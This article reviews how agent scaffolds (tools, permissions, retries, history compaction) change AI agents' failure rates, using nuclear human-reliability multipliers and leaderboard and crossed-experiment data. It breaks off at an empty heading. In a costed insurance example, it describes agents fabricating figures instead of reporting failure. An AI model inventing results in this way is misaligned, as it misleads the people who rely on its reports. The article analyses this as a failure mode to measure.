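# How tools, permissions and scaffolding change the failure rates of AI agents

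## Agents, scaffolds and the interface factor in human reliability analysis

An AI agent is a language model combined with a program that lets it act. Neither can complete a task without the other. The model alone only turns text into more text. The program gives the model instructions and a set of tools (a command line, a web browser, a hospital's record system), carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns the results and eventually ends the run. Engineers call this program the scaffold, and many papers call it the harness.

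An AI agent's failure may come from the model, but it may also come from a tool with an ambiguous description, an error message that never reached the model, or a summary that left out a figure the task depended on. Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem for about half a century. In human reliability analysis, they estimate how likely an operator is to make a given error, then adjust the estimate for working conditions, including the quality of the controls and displays. A comparable adjustment for AI agents would let a risk analyst estimate, before deployment, how much a badly described tool or a broad set of permissions raises the chance of failure. Whether the evidence can support such an adjustment depends partly on what counts as the scaffold and how its effect is measured.

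### One run of an agent

An agent works in a loop. At each step the scaffold builds the context, which is all the text the model receives: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the history so far. The model responds with an action, usually a tool call. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the history and applies a stopping rule. Unless the rule ends the run, the cycle repeats with a longer context. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for the company's agent-building kit, describes the same cycle, in which the developer controls tools, permissions, cost limits and output.

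In a worked example from Anthropic, a model fixes a bug in a program's login code. In the first turn, the model runs the program's tests from the command line, and the scaffold returns output showing three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The last turn is a short report with no tool call, which ends the loop. A developer can also cap the number of turns that contain tool calls. A cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit, and the model would have failed the task despite having the same ability to find the bug.

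Long runs can also exhaust a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle at once, input and output combined. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex grows with the conversation, so an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls could fill the window. The history then has to be shortened, and the model works without whatever was removed.

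### The scaffold as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a controlled study of agents on medical tasks, give the loop a formal definition. A scaffold *h* is a triple of procedures (*C*, *U*, *T*) that runs a model *m* on a task *x*. The state *s* holds everything that persists between steps: the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the environment and the remaining budget. As long as *T*(*s*) = 0, the scaffold repeats three operations:

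- *c* = *C*(*s*): the context procedure turns the state into the text *c* that the model receives.
- *a* ~ π(· | *c*): the model produces an action *a*, drawn from its distribution of responses to *c*.
- (*o*, *s*′) ~ *U*(· | *s*, *a*; *x*): the execution procedure carries out the action, collects the result *o* and updates the state to *s*′.

*T* is the stopping procedure. When it ends the run, the task's scoring rule gives the whole trajectory a score between 0 and 1. This score is a property of the pair (*m*, *h*). The model's only role in the loop is to choose *a*, and it has access to *c* but never to *s* itself.

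Most of the features that engineers argue about fit into this scheme, though some belong to two parts of it. Tool descriptions belong to *C* because the scaffold writes them into the context along with the instructions. Each consists of a name, text and a parameter schema that describe what the tool does and how to call it. The interface as a whole involves both *C* and *U*, because it also includes which commands exist and the form in which their results come back. Wang and colleagues use the term "tool exposure" for whether the model receives every tool directly or must search for it first. They point out that changing it alters both the descriptions in *C* and the routing and feedback in *U*.

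Retries are part of *U*, and a single loop can include several kinds. According to Avala AI's documentation for its own agent, the scaffold tries again when the model provider limits the rate of requests, shortens the history when the prompt is too long, and asks for a continuation when a response breaks off at the length limit. The permission check, also part of *U*, comes later in the loop, after the scaffold has extracted a tool call from the model's response and before it runs anything. For each tool and pattern of use, the check allows the call, denies it or asks a person. A scaffold can also restrict an agent by leaving a tool out of the context, which changes *C*. Other limits lie outside the scaffold. For example, if the agent's database password permits only reading, the agent cannot use it to delete a record, whatever its instructions or tool settings.

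History management also falls under two headings, because *U* determines what the state keeps and *C* determines which parts of it the model receives. The two common techniques are compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter summary that the agent continues from, and observation masking, which replaces old tool outputs with placeholders but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. Compaction often needs an extra model call to write the summary. Wang and colleagues treat such calls as part of *U* and count them toward the run's budget. The limits on turns, time and spending belong to *T*.

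Other definitions draw the boundary in much the same place. Anthropic lists context management with automatic compaction, tools and permissions among the components built on its "agent harness". Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, break down the steps that produce a benchmark score and assign context construction, tool calls, parsing, retries, summarization and stopping to the scaffold. Under a definition this broad, two commercial scaffolds will usually differ in all three procedures at once, so a comparison between them can show that the scaffold matters but not which part of it does. Identifying that part requires experiments that change one part at a time.

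### Performance-shaping factors

Human reliability analysis starts from a nominal error probability, the chance of error that an analyst assumes under ordinary conditions. The analyst then multiplies this probability by performance-shaping factors for conditions such as stress, training or interface quality. The factor is above one if the condition makes error more likely and below one if it makes error less likely.

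SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, is a simple method of human reliability analysis. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) explains that it divides an operator's work into diagnosis, with a nominal error probability of 0.01, and action, with 0.001. SPAR-H then adjusts these probabilities for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. A poor interface multiplies the error probability of an action by 10, from 0.001 to 0.01. If the operator is also under high stress, the probability doubles to 0.02.

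The interface factor has four levels in the current edition of the method, which the commission issued in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6883. The right-hand column shows where each multiplier comes from in THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, an older and much more detailed handbook of error probabilities.

| Interface level | Multiplier | Error probability, diagnosis | Error probability, action | Basis in THERP |
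|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or misleading | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 | A manual control that works against strong expectations: 0.05 |
| Poor | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | An unclear or ambiguous label: 0.01 |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | A clear and unambiguous label: 0.001 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | None |

The evidence for these numbers is thinner than their wide use might suggest. The factor of ten for a poor interface is the ratio of two entries in a THERP table on valve labels. That table has five grades of degradation, and the developers of SPAR-H chose one. They found no THERP entry for a missing or misleading interface, so they used the worst one they could find for interfaces in general, a control whose design "violates a strong population stereotype". They rejected a related entry ten times as high because it included the effect of stress, which SPAR-H treats separately. All of these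 entries describe physical actions, but SPAR-H uses the same interface multipliers for diagnosis without basing them on a separate entry. The 0.5 for a good interface has no direct link to THERP or to any data, and Boring and Blackman attribute the values below one to expert judgment.

The multipliers have also changed. In the 1995 version of the method, the multiplier for a poor interface was 5 in an old plant, 3 in a retrofitted plant and 2 in a new one. The developers had matched "poor" to different THERP entries, and by 2005 a single multiplier of 10 had replaced all three. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that real influences on performance may not multiply as the method prescribes and may not be independent of one another. Analysts found SPAR-H useful, but it is a working convention with documented origins rather than a measured standard that agent research has yet to reach.

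More recent work criticizes the same weakness. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), a proposal for simulating control-room teams with language models, objects that performance-shaping factors are treated as fixed multipliers, although in practice they interact and change during an event. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, argue that static multipliers miss many of the errors that digital control rooms introduced, such as confusion about which mode a screen is in. They consider IDHEAS, a newer method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, better suited to such settings. It traces failures to breakdowns in detection, understanding, decision-making or action. Both criticisms concern human operators but also apply to AI agents. An agent works only through digital interfaces, and its circumstances change during a run as the history fills up and earlier results drop out.

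SPAR-H's concept of a nominal operator has to be changed before it can be applied to agents. It works for people because trained operators are similar and stay in their jobs for years, whereas models differ widely and developers replace them within months. An agent also has no error rate independent of its scaffold, since under the definition above a model never acts without one. A nominal error probability for an agent would have to be defined for a specific model, reference scaffold and kind of task, and every multiplier would be relative to those choices.

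### Percentage points, odds ratios and variance shares

Researchers report the effect of a scaffold in three ways, and the choice among them can change the apparent result a great deal.

The most common measure of a scaffold's effect on the failure rate is the difference in percentage points. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks in one scaffold and 4% in another, the effect is 3 points. This measure is easy to understand and converts directly into a count, here three more failures in every hundred tasks.

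An odds ratio compares the same two rates by dividing the odds of failure in one condition by the odds in the other. The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of failure. For 4% against 1%, the odds ratio is (0.04/0.96) ÷ (0.01/0.99), or about 4.1. When failures are rare, this is close to the plain ratio of the failure rates. Unlike the plain ratio, the odds ratio is simply inverted if one counts successes instead of failures. Multiplying odds also never pushes a probability above one, whereas multiplying a failure rate of 30% by ten gives an impossible 300%. This is one reason to prefer odds in a risk model built on multipliers like those of SPAR-H.

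A variance share answers a different question: of all the spread in a table of results, how much goes with the scaffold? Wang and colleagues run every model in every scaffold several times and write each average score as a sum of five terms:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run deviation

The model effect is the difference between a model's average and the overall mean, and the scaffold effect is the same for scaffolds. The interaction is the part of a pair's result that these two effects don't explain, as when a scaffold suits one model and hampers another. Squaring the last four terms, summing each over all runs and dividing each sum by their total gives four shares that add up to 100%.

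An invented example shows how far the three measures can diverge. Suppose an analyst tests a strong model and a weak model, each in both a good scaffold and a poor one, and repeated runs give identical results.

| | Failures in good scaffold | Failures in poor scaffold | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4.1 |
| Weak model | 40% | 43% | 3 points | 1.1 |

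The poor scaffold raises both models' failure rates by 3 percentage points, which looks modest. The odds ratio for the weak model is modest too, but the strong model fails four times as often with the poor scaffold, which an operator who had planned for one failure in a hundred would notice quickly. The scaffold looks negligible when measured by its share of the variance. The two models' average failure rates differ by 39 points and the two scaffolds' averages by only 3, so the scaffold accounts for 3² / (3² + 39²), or about 0.6% of the variance.

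Suppose the analyst now replaces the weak model with one that fails on 2% of tasks in the good scaffold and 5% in the poor one. The same scaffolds still make a 3-point difference for each model. But the models' averages are now only 1 point apart, so the scaffold's share rises to 3² / (3² + 1²) = 90%.

This dependence on the sample bears on a current disagreement about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, while Wang and colleagues attribute 58% of the variance to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between them and 18% to differences between repeated runs. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to frontier models of comparable ability, where the model's share will be smallest. The scaffold's share also depends on whether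 it includes the interaction. Wang and colleagues include it when they conclude that about a quarter of the variance depends on the scaffold, and without it the share would be 12%.

For a risk model, variance shares are perhaps best used as a warning about interactions. They do not show which scaffold is safer or by how much, and they describe a collection of models and scaffolds, whereas an analyst usually has to assess one pair. An analyst can use an odds ratio directly in a calculation if the study also reports the baseline failure rate. Without the baseline, an odds ratio of 4 could mean three extra failures in a hundred tasks or three in a hundred thousand.

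### Failure rate, error profile and severity

All three measures treat failure as binary, but a change to a scaffold can alter the kind of failure or its severity without changing the failure rate. The expected loss per task is the sum, over every kind of failure, of its probability multiplied by its severity. Severity is the loss that kind of failure causes, and the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities. The error profile is how failures divide among no answer, a wrong answer, an honest report of failure, a fabrication (a specific result that the agent asserts but never validly obtained) and a harmful action.

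An agent that looks up figures for insurance claims might fail on 5 claims in 100 under either of two scaffolds. Under the first, it reports that it could not find the figure in four of the five cases and invents a figure in the fifth. Under the second, it invents four figures and reports one failure. If a reported failure costs $10 of a clerk's time and an invented figure costs $500 to discover and correct, the losses per hundred claims are $540 under the first scaffold and $2,010 under the second. A benchmark that records only success and failure would rate the two scaffolds as equal. Wang and colleagues found that their scaffolds usually varied more in how often the agent answered at all than in its scores on the questions that every scaffold answered, which is some evidence that real scaffolds differ in this way.

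Severity depends largely on permission scope, the set of actions and resources that an agent's tools and credentials allow it to reach. If an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the error may waste a few minutes if its password allows only reading, but the same error may destroy a company's customer records if the password also allows deletion. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything a single wrong action could damage. None of SPAR-H's eight factors represents blast radius, because the method estimates only the probability of an operator's error and leaves the consequences to the wider model of the plant. Narrow permissions may also affect the failure rate, for instance when a denied tool call prevents the agent from finishing legitimate work. The same setting then makes failure more frequent but less severe, and an analyst who combined both effects into one multiplier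 could not tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

### Size, consistency and measurability

A property of a scaffold deserves its own term in a quantitative risk model only if the evidence for it passes three tests.

The effect of a scaffold property should at least exceed the variation between repeated runs of the same agent, which in the medical study was larger than the scaffold's average effect. It should also be large compared with the analyst's uncertainty about the nominal error probability. SPAR-H's interface multipliers range from 0.5 to 50. A scaffold property that shifts the odds of failure by a tenth may be worth fixing, but adding it to a model whose baseline could be wrong by a factor of three would make the estimate look more precise without making it much more accurate.

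Consistency across models and tasks is probably the harder requirement. A multiplier works only if the same condition has roughly the same effect wherever it occurs. If a way of presenting tools halves the odds of failure for one model and doubles them for another, the geometric mean of the multipliers is one, which is wrong for both models. The interaction term measures this variation, and in Wang and colleagues' results it was as large as the scaffold's average effect. Where interactions are that strong, an analyst may have to estimate the factor separately for each model, or test the specific model and scaffold together instead of using a multiplier.

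To measure a condition's effect, an analyst must be able to rate the condition before deployment by inspecting the scaffold, and a second analyst should arrive at the same rating. "Poor tool description" is of little use as a level until someone has defined what makes a description poor. The failures must also be countable, which is easy for a missing answer and much harder for a plausible fabrication. Collecting data, at least, is easier with agents than with people. Boring and Blackman report that little is known about human performance under extreme stress, because such research is difficult and ethically fraught. Wang and colleagues tested five models in 8,025 runs, and could repeat the tests whenever a new model appeared.

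## What public leaderboards show about models and scaffolds

Public leaderboards provide the most evidence on how agents perform in different scaffolds. A leaderboard lists the scores of many agents on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, which researchers have studied especially closely, consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its code change passes the project's hidden tests. When a model appears in several scaffolds, readers can compare its scores across them.

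### One model in several scaffolds

The same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, and on some benchmarks they tested the same models with both a scaffold designed for the task and a generalist one. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues cite gaps from the same leaderboard on the Mini subset of 34 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for GPT-5, and nearly 48 points for o4-mini.

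Other sources report smaller gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, found that switching scaffolds changed scores on the full SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues take their figures for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, from Morph, a vendor of tools for coding agents. In those figures, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 45.9% of the tasks in SEAL, a standardized scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scores of the six leading models in SEAL spanned only 4.9 points.

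In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the public SWE-bench submissions without running any models. Across nine scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues. The table converts the gaps into failure rates and odds ratios where the baseline is known.

| Benchmark | Model | Failures in better scaffold | Failures in worse scaffold | Difference | Odds ratio |
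|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 66% | 34 points | 4.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | 54% | 88% | 34 points | 6.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 66.4% | 29.8 points | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.6% | 54.1% | 9.5 points | 1.5 |

These are mostly extreme cases. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the best of nine scaffolds with the worst, and this kind of range tends to widen as more scaffolds are compared. Across all models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points. Some of that variation occurs even when the scaffold stays the same. Liu and colleagues found five cases in which a team had submitted the same model in the same scaffold more than once, and the median range in those cases was 5.4 points.

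### Why the gaps are hard to attribute

Developers choose a model and a scaffold together and then tune one to suit the other. Anthropic can adapt Claude Code to its own models and could also train those models inside it. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues raise this possibility in an analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. If Anthropic does this, part of Claude Code's advantage on SWE-bench Pro comes from the pairing and might disappear with another company's model.

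Most leaderboards also have too few overlapping entries to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) counted 111 models and 65 scaffolds in 166 usable runs on SWE-bench Verified. Ninety-three of the models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the scaffolds ran only one model. If a new model appears only in its developer's scaffold and scores ten points above its rivals, the cause could be a better model, a better scaffold or careful tuning of the pair, and more entries of this kind would not show which.

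The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has better coverage but still has gaps. On USACO, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, its data include 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so just one model ran in both. A high score can also come from leaked benchmark data rather than a well-engineered scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues inspected the logs and found that one scaffold for a customer-service benchmark had benchmark examples in its prompt, so they discarded its results.

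Scores also vary with how an evaluator accesses the model. Epoch AI found that an open model's score could depend on which company hosted it, for example because of cut-off responses or rate limits. It also cites a report by the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark after changing only the programming interface. Two leaderboard entries with the same model name may therefore differ in more than their scaffolds.

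Statistical controls may not remove these problems. Gundlach and colleagues regressed scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on price and benchmark, then added either the models or the scaffolds as explanatory variables. The scaffolds explained more of the remaining variance than the models did. But most scaffolds in the data ran on a single benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Controlling for price probably also removes part of the difference between models, since better models often cost more. The result describes performance at a given price, and estimating how often an agent fails requires a different calculation.

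### Dividing ability between model, scaffold and pair

Bulut offers the most careful attempt so far to separate the parts. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate a test taker's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the agents are the test takers and the tasks are the questions. If *p* is the probability that an agent resolves a task, then

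log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. An agent with a 50% chance of success has a value of zero, and one more logit raises that chance to 73%. The pair term includes the interaction between model and scaffold, but also random variation between runs and differences not recorded in the labels, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

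Bulut treats the terms as draws from normal distributions and estimates the variance of each. Each share of ability is the variance of the model, scaffold or pair term divided by the sum of all three. The data were 166 runs on 500 tasks, or 83,000 results. Bulut dropped two other runs because their task files contradicted their reported scores. Including them would have raised the pair variance more than fivefold, so the corrupted files could have produced a false finding of strong interaction between models and scaffolds.

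Across all 166 runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38%, and the specific pairing of the two for 9%. Bulut doesn't trust this split because, when a scaffold has run only one model, the data constrain only the sum of their effects, and the assumed distributions largely determine how that sum is divided. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a "connected core" of 35 runs, keeping only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran at least two models.

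| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% (54–93%) | 14% (2–39%) | 5% (2–14%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% (82–93%) | 8% (4–14%) | 4% (2–6%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The ranges in parentheses are 95% bootstrap intervals, which Bulut obtained by simulating new data from the fitted model and repeating the analysis. They are very wide for the SWE-bench core, where the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, and a test of whether the scaffold term was needed was inconclusive. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, gives firmer estimates because more than half of its models ran in several scaffolds and most runs made five attempts at each task.

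The scaffold's share of the variance fell from 38% to 14% in the core mainly because the variance between models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. The variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. One standard deviation between scaffolds in the core is still 0.92 logits, which multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.5, compared with about 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It does not follow that such estimates can serve as risk factors.

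Bulut also tested whether the pair term was necessary. Without it, a scaffold would give every model the same advantage in logits. The tests decisively rejected this strictly additive version on both benchmarks. The additive part still predicted new combinations fairly well, meaning runs whose model and scaffold each appeared in the fitting data but never together. For 36 such runs on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted share of resolved tasks was off by 7.4 points on average. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the error was 4.1 points.

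However, a simpler forecast did about as well. Using the same model's average score in other scaffolds gave an error of 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Knowing the scaffold therefore improved the forecast by less than a point on one benchmark and not at all on the other, which suggests that a scaffold's average effect may not transfer well from one model to another.

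### Why the same data looked additive and non-additive

Two earlier analyses of overlapping data reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) combined four coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and modeled an agent's ability as the sum of a model term and a scaffold term. They concluded that the two do not interact. Liu and colleagues compared scaffolds across pairs of models and found significant interactions in six of nine tests, with the ranking of the scaffolds reversing in two.

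Ge and colleagues scored predictions by AUC, which is not very sensitive to interactions between models and scaffolds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Their additive model reached 0.939 on SWE-bench Verified, only 0.001 below a model that gave every agent its own ability. But the AUC was still 0.937 when they replaced the sum of the model and scaffold terms with the larger of the two. That rule describes agents very differently, because it implies that a weak scaffold does no harm to a strong model.

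AUC barely distinguishes the two rules because most of the predictable variation comes from the tasks. Bulut found that task difficulty alone gave an AUC of 0.92 within a run. Ge and colleagues also had sparse data. In their combined analysis, 46 of 72 scaffolds appeared only once, and the term for such a scaffold can absorb any interaction between it and the one model it ran. Ge and colleagues warn that additivity may stop holding as developers train models alongside specialized scaffolds.

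Liu and colleagues used a test much better suited to finding interactions between models and scaffolds. All agents attempted the same 500 issues, so the researchers could check whether one scaffold's lead over another changed with the model. EPAM's scaffold resolved 95 more issues than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more with Claude 4 Sonnet. It also beat Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with GPT-4o it resolved 26% of the issues while they resolved 38% to 39%.

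The reversal against Agentless is less certain than its significance level suggests. The published figures imply that EPAM led by only two or three points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EPAM's score in that comparison averaged three submissions, which resolved 198, 277 and 314 issues. If only the weakest had been used, Agentless would have led with both models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the significance test accounts for the choice of issues but not for changes between submissions.

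They also fitted an additive model to the connected part of their data and obtained an R² of 0.989. This is weak evidence for additivity. With ten scaffolds and seven models, the fit used 16 free parameters to match 20 average scores, so it would have been close almost regardless of how scaffolds work.

The two readings are compatible because interactions between models and scaffolds are small compared with the differences between models, but not compared with the differences between scaffolds. In Bulut's analysis, two models changed order in only 2 of 15 comparisons between scaffolds, and the gaps were small both times. An operator who has already chosen a model can ignore the variance due to the model. Interactions account for 27% of the remaining variance in the SWE-bench core and 31% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, although some of that is noise.

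A scaffold's effect on performance also depends on the task. Ge and colleagues ranked Claude Code 65th of 72 scaffolds because Claude Opus 4.5 performed better in at least four others on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Pro, the same model scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL. These results don't establish that Claude Code's ranking reversed, since it was compared with different scaffolds, but a single quality rating for it would be misleading on at least one of the benchmarks.

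### Ranking models and ranking agents

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far a leaderboard's ranking would survive a change of tasks or scaffolds. They analyzed the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard with another variance model. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, they define reliability as

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *MT*/*t* + *MS*/*s* + *R*/(*ts*))

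Here *M* is the variance between models, *MT* is the variance from models doing better on particular tasks, *MS* is the variance from models doing better in particular scaffolds, and *R* is residual variation. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except *MS*/*s*. If *MS* equaled *M* and there were two scaffolds, reliability could not exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark had.

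The estimated reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. When Hardy and colleagues ranked complete agents, each a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. Agent rankings were more reliable because how well a model suits its scaffold is part of an agent's performance, but a source of error when ranking models alone.

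They also estimated how similar the rankings of the same models would be in two different scaffolds. The estimated agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The low figure is probably because Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in one called SeeAct, a pattern Kapoor and colleagues had already noticed. But each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

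When Hardy and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, they could not tell whether models or scaffolds varied more, whereas Bulut found that models dominated on both coding benchmarks. Differences between the samples probably explain much of this disagreement. The SWE-bench data span three years of rapid progress in models, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard mostly compares specialized scaffolds with generalist ones. Hardy and colleagues caution that any benchmark ranks models less reliably when they are closely matched.

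Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, which is a problem for risk models because they need failure rates. They also estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds with the same average score could therefore fail on different tasks, and an operator whose work resembles only some of the benchmark's tasks would see a difference that the average does not show. These results favor testing the exact agent that an operator plans to deploy.

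### From benchmark scores to failures in use

Leaderboard tasks are deliberately difficult, and even the best run in Bulut's SWE-bench data failed on about a fifth of them. An average prediction error of 4 percentage points is tolerable when an agent fails half the time, but it is twice the failure rate of an agent that an operator expects to fail on 2% of routine tasks. These data don't show that a scaffold's effect, measured in logits, stays the same when failures become rare.

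The scores also don't measure severity. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web agent receives a zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. Their logs provide some evidence of how the scaffold affects results. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. This is only a correlation, since harder tasks may expose agents to more obstacles. Changing the scaffold in a controlled experiment is a better way to establish a cause.

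In one case, the logs show how the scaffold contributed to failures. AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, instructs agents to return a blank answer when they cannot find the information. The scaffold's instructions required an answer in every case, with a separate field to mark it as unsuccessful. Some models tried to follow both instructions by returning an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the benchmark scored as a wrong answer.

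## Experiments that swap the whole scaffold

Leaderboards show only the pairings of model and scaffold that developers chose to submit. In a crossed experiment, one group of researchers runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, so any difference in a model's score between scaffolds must come from the scaffold or from chance. The experiment can't show which part of the scaffold caused the difference.

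Researchers published at least eight crossed experiments in 2026, and their results look contradictory. The largest gap between two scaffolds running the same model was 7.5 percentage points in one experiment and almost 45 in another. The scaffold accounted for 12% of the variance in the medical study by Wang and colleagues, but only 0.3% in a study of coding tasks.

### Small gaps and large gaps

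The 0.3% comes from tasks that the models nearly always solved. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues repaired a coding benchmark, kept 642 tasks, and ran three models on them in three scaffolds, with one attempt per task. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and set no time limit on commands. The table shows failure rates calculated from the published scores.

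| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Odds ratio, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 1.8 |
| Inkling | 10.1% | 15.9% | 8.4% | 2.1 |

For the first two models, swapping the scaffold changes the score by less than two points. The differences for GLM-5.3 could be due to chance, but the gap between Pi and OpenCode for Kimi K3 is statistically significant, with the odds of failure almost 80% higher in Pi. For Inkling, the odds of failure are twice as high.

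*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found small gaps in success, although its tasks were much harder. Two models were run in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and they solved between 38% and 50%. Success rates for the same model never differed by more than 8 percentage points between any two scaffolds. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The number of turns was similar, so the extra tokens came from longer turns, or possibly from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens.

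Other experiments found much larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web browsing and file reading. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, so its odds of failure were about four times as high in ReAct.

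This 28-point gap combines the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. Starace had planned to give all three scaffolds the same tools, but ReAct ran with its default set, which had an interactive web browser and no text editor. The other two had web search and an editor. The planning scaffolds offer a cleaner comparison because they had identical tools. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 25% of the time in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 14% in the planner-then-executor scaffold, an odds ratio of about 2.

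The second problem was that Anthropic's servers sometimes returned an error code that the company's own programming library could not read, which ended many Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point gap for Opus excludes those runs, and counting them as failures shrinks it to 14 points. The larger figure is the better estimate of the combined effect of the scaffold's design and tools, but an operator using the same software at the time would have seen a gap closer to 14 points.

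On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the same change of scaffold helped one leading model and hurt another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds on 63 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 failed 43% of them in the OpenHands scaffold and 70% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra failed 51% in OpenHands and 40% in Pi. Moving from OpenHands to Pi therefore multiplied the odds of failure by 3.1 for Claude and by 0.64 for GPT, so no single multiplier for Pi would describe both models.

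Swapping the scaffold can change scores a little or a lot, even within a single experiment. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because it had trouble with Goose's tools. On 26 further tasks involving images or other non-text material, Kimi K3 scored 72.7 in OpenClaw and 28.1 in Codex, though 26 tasks is a small sample.

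### Differences between identical runs

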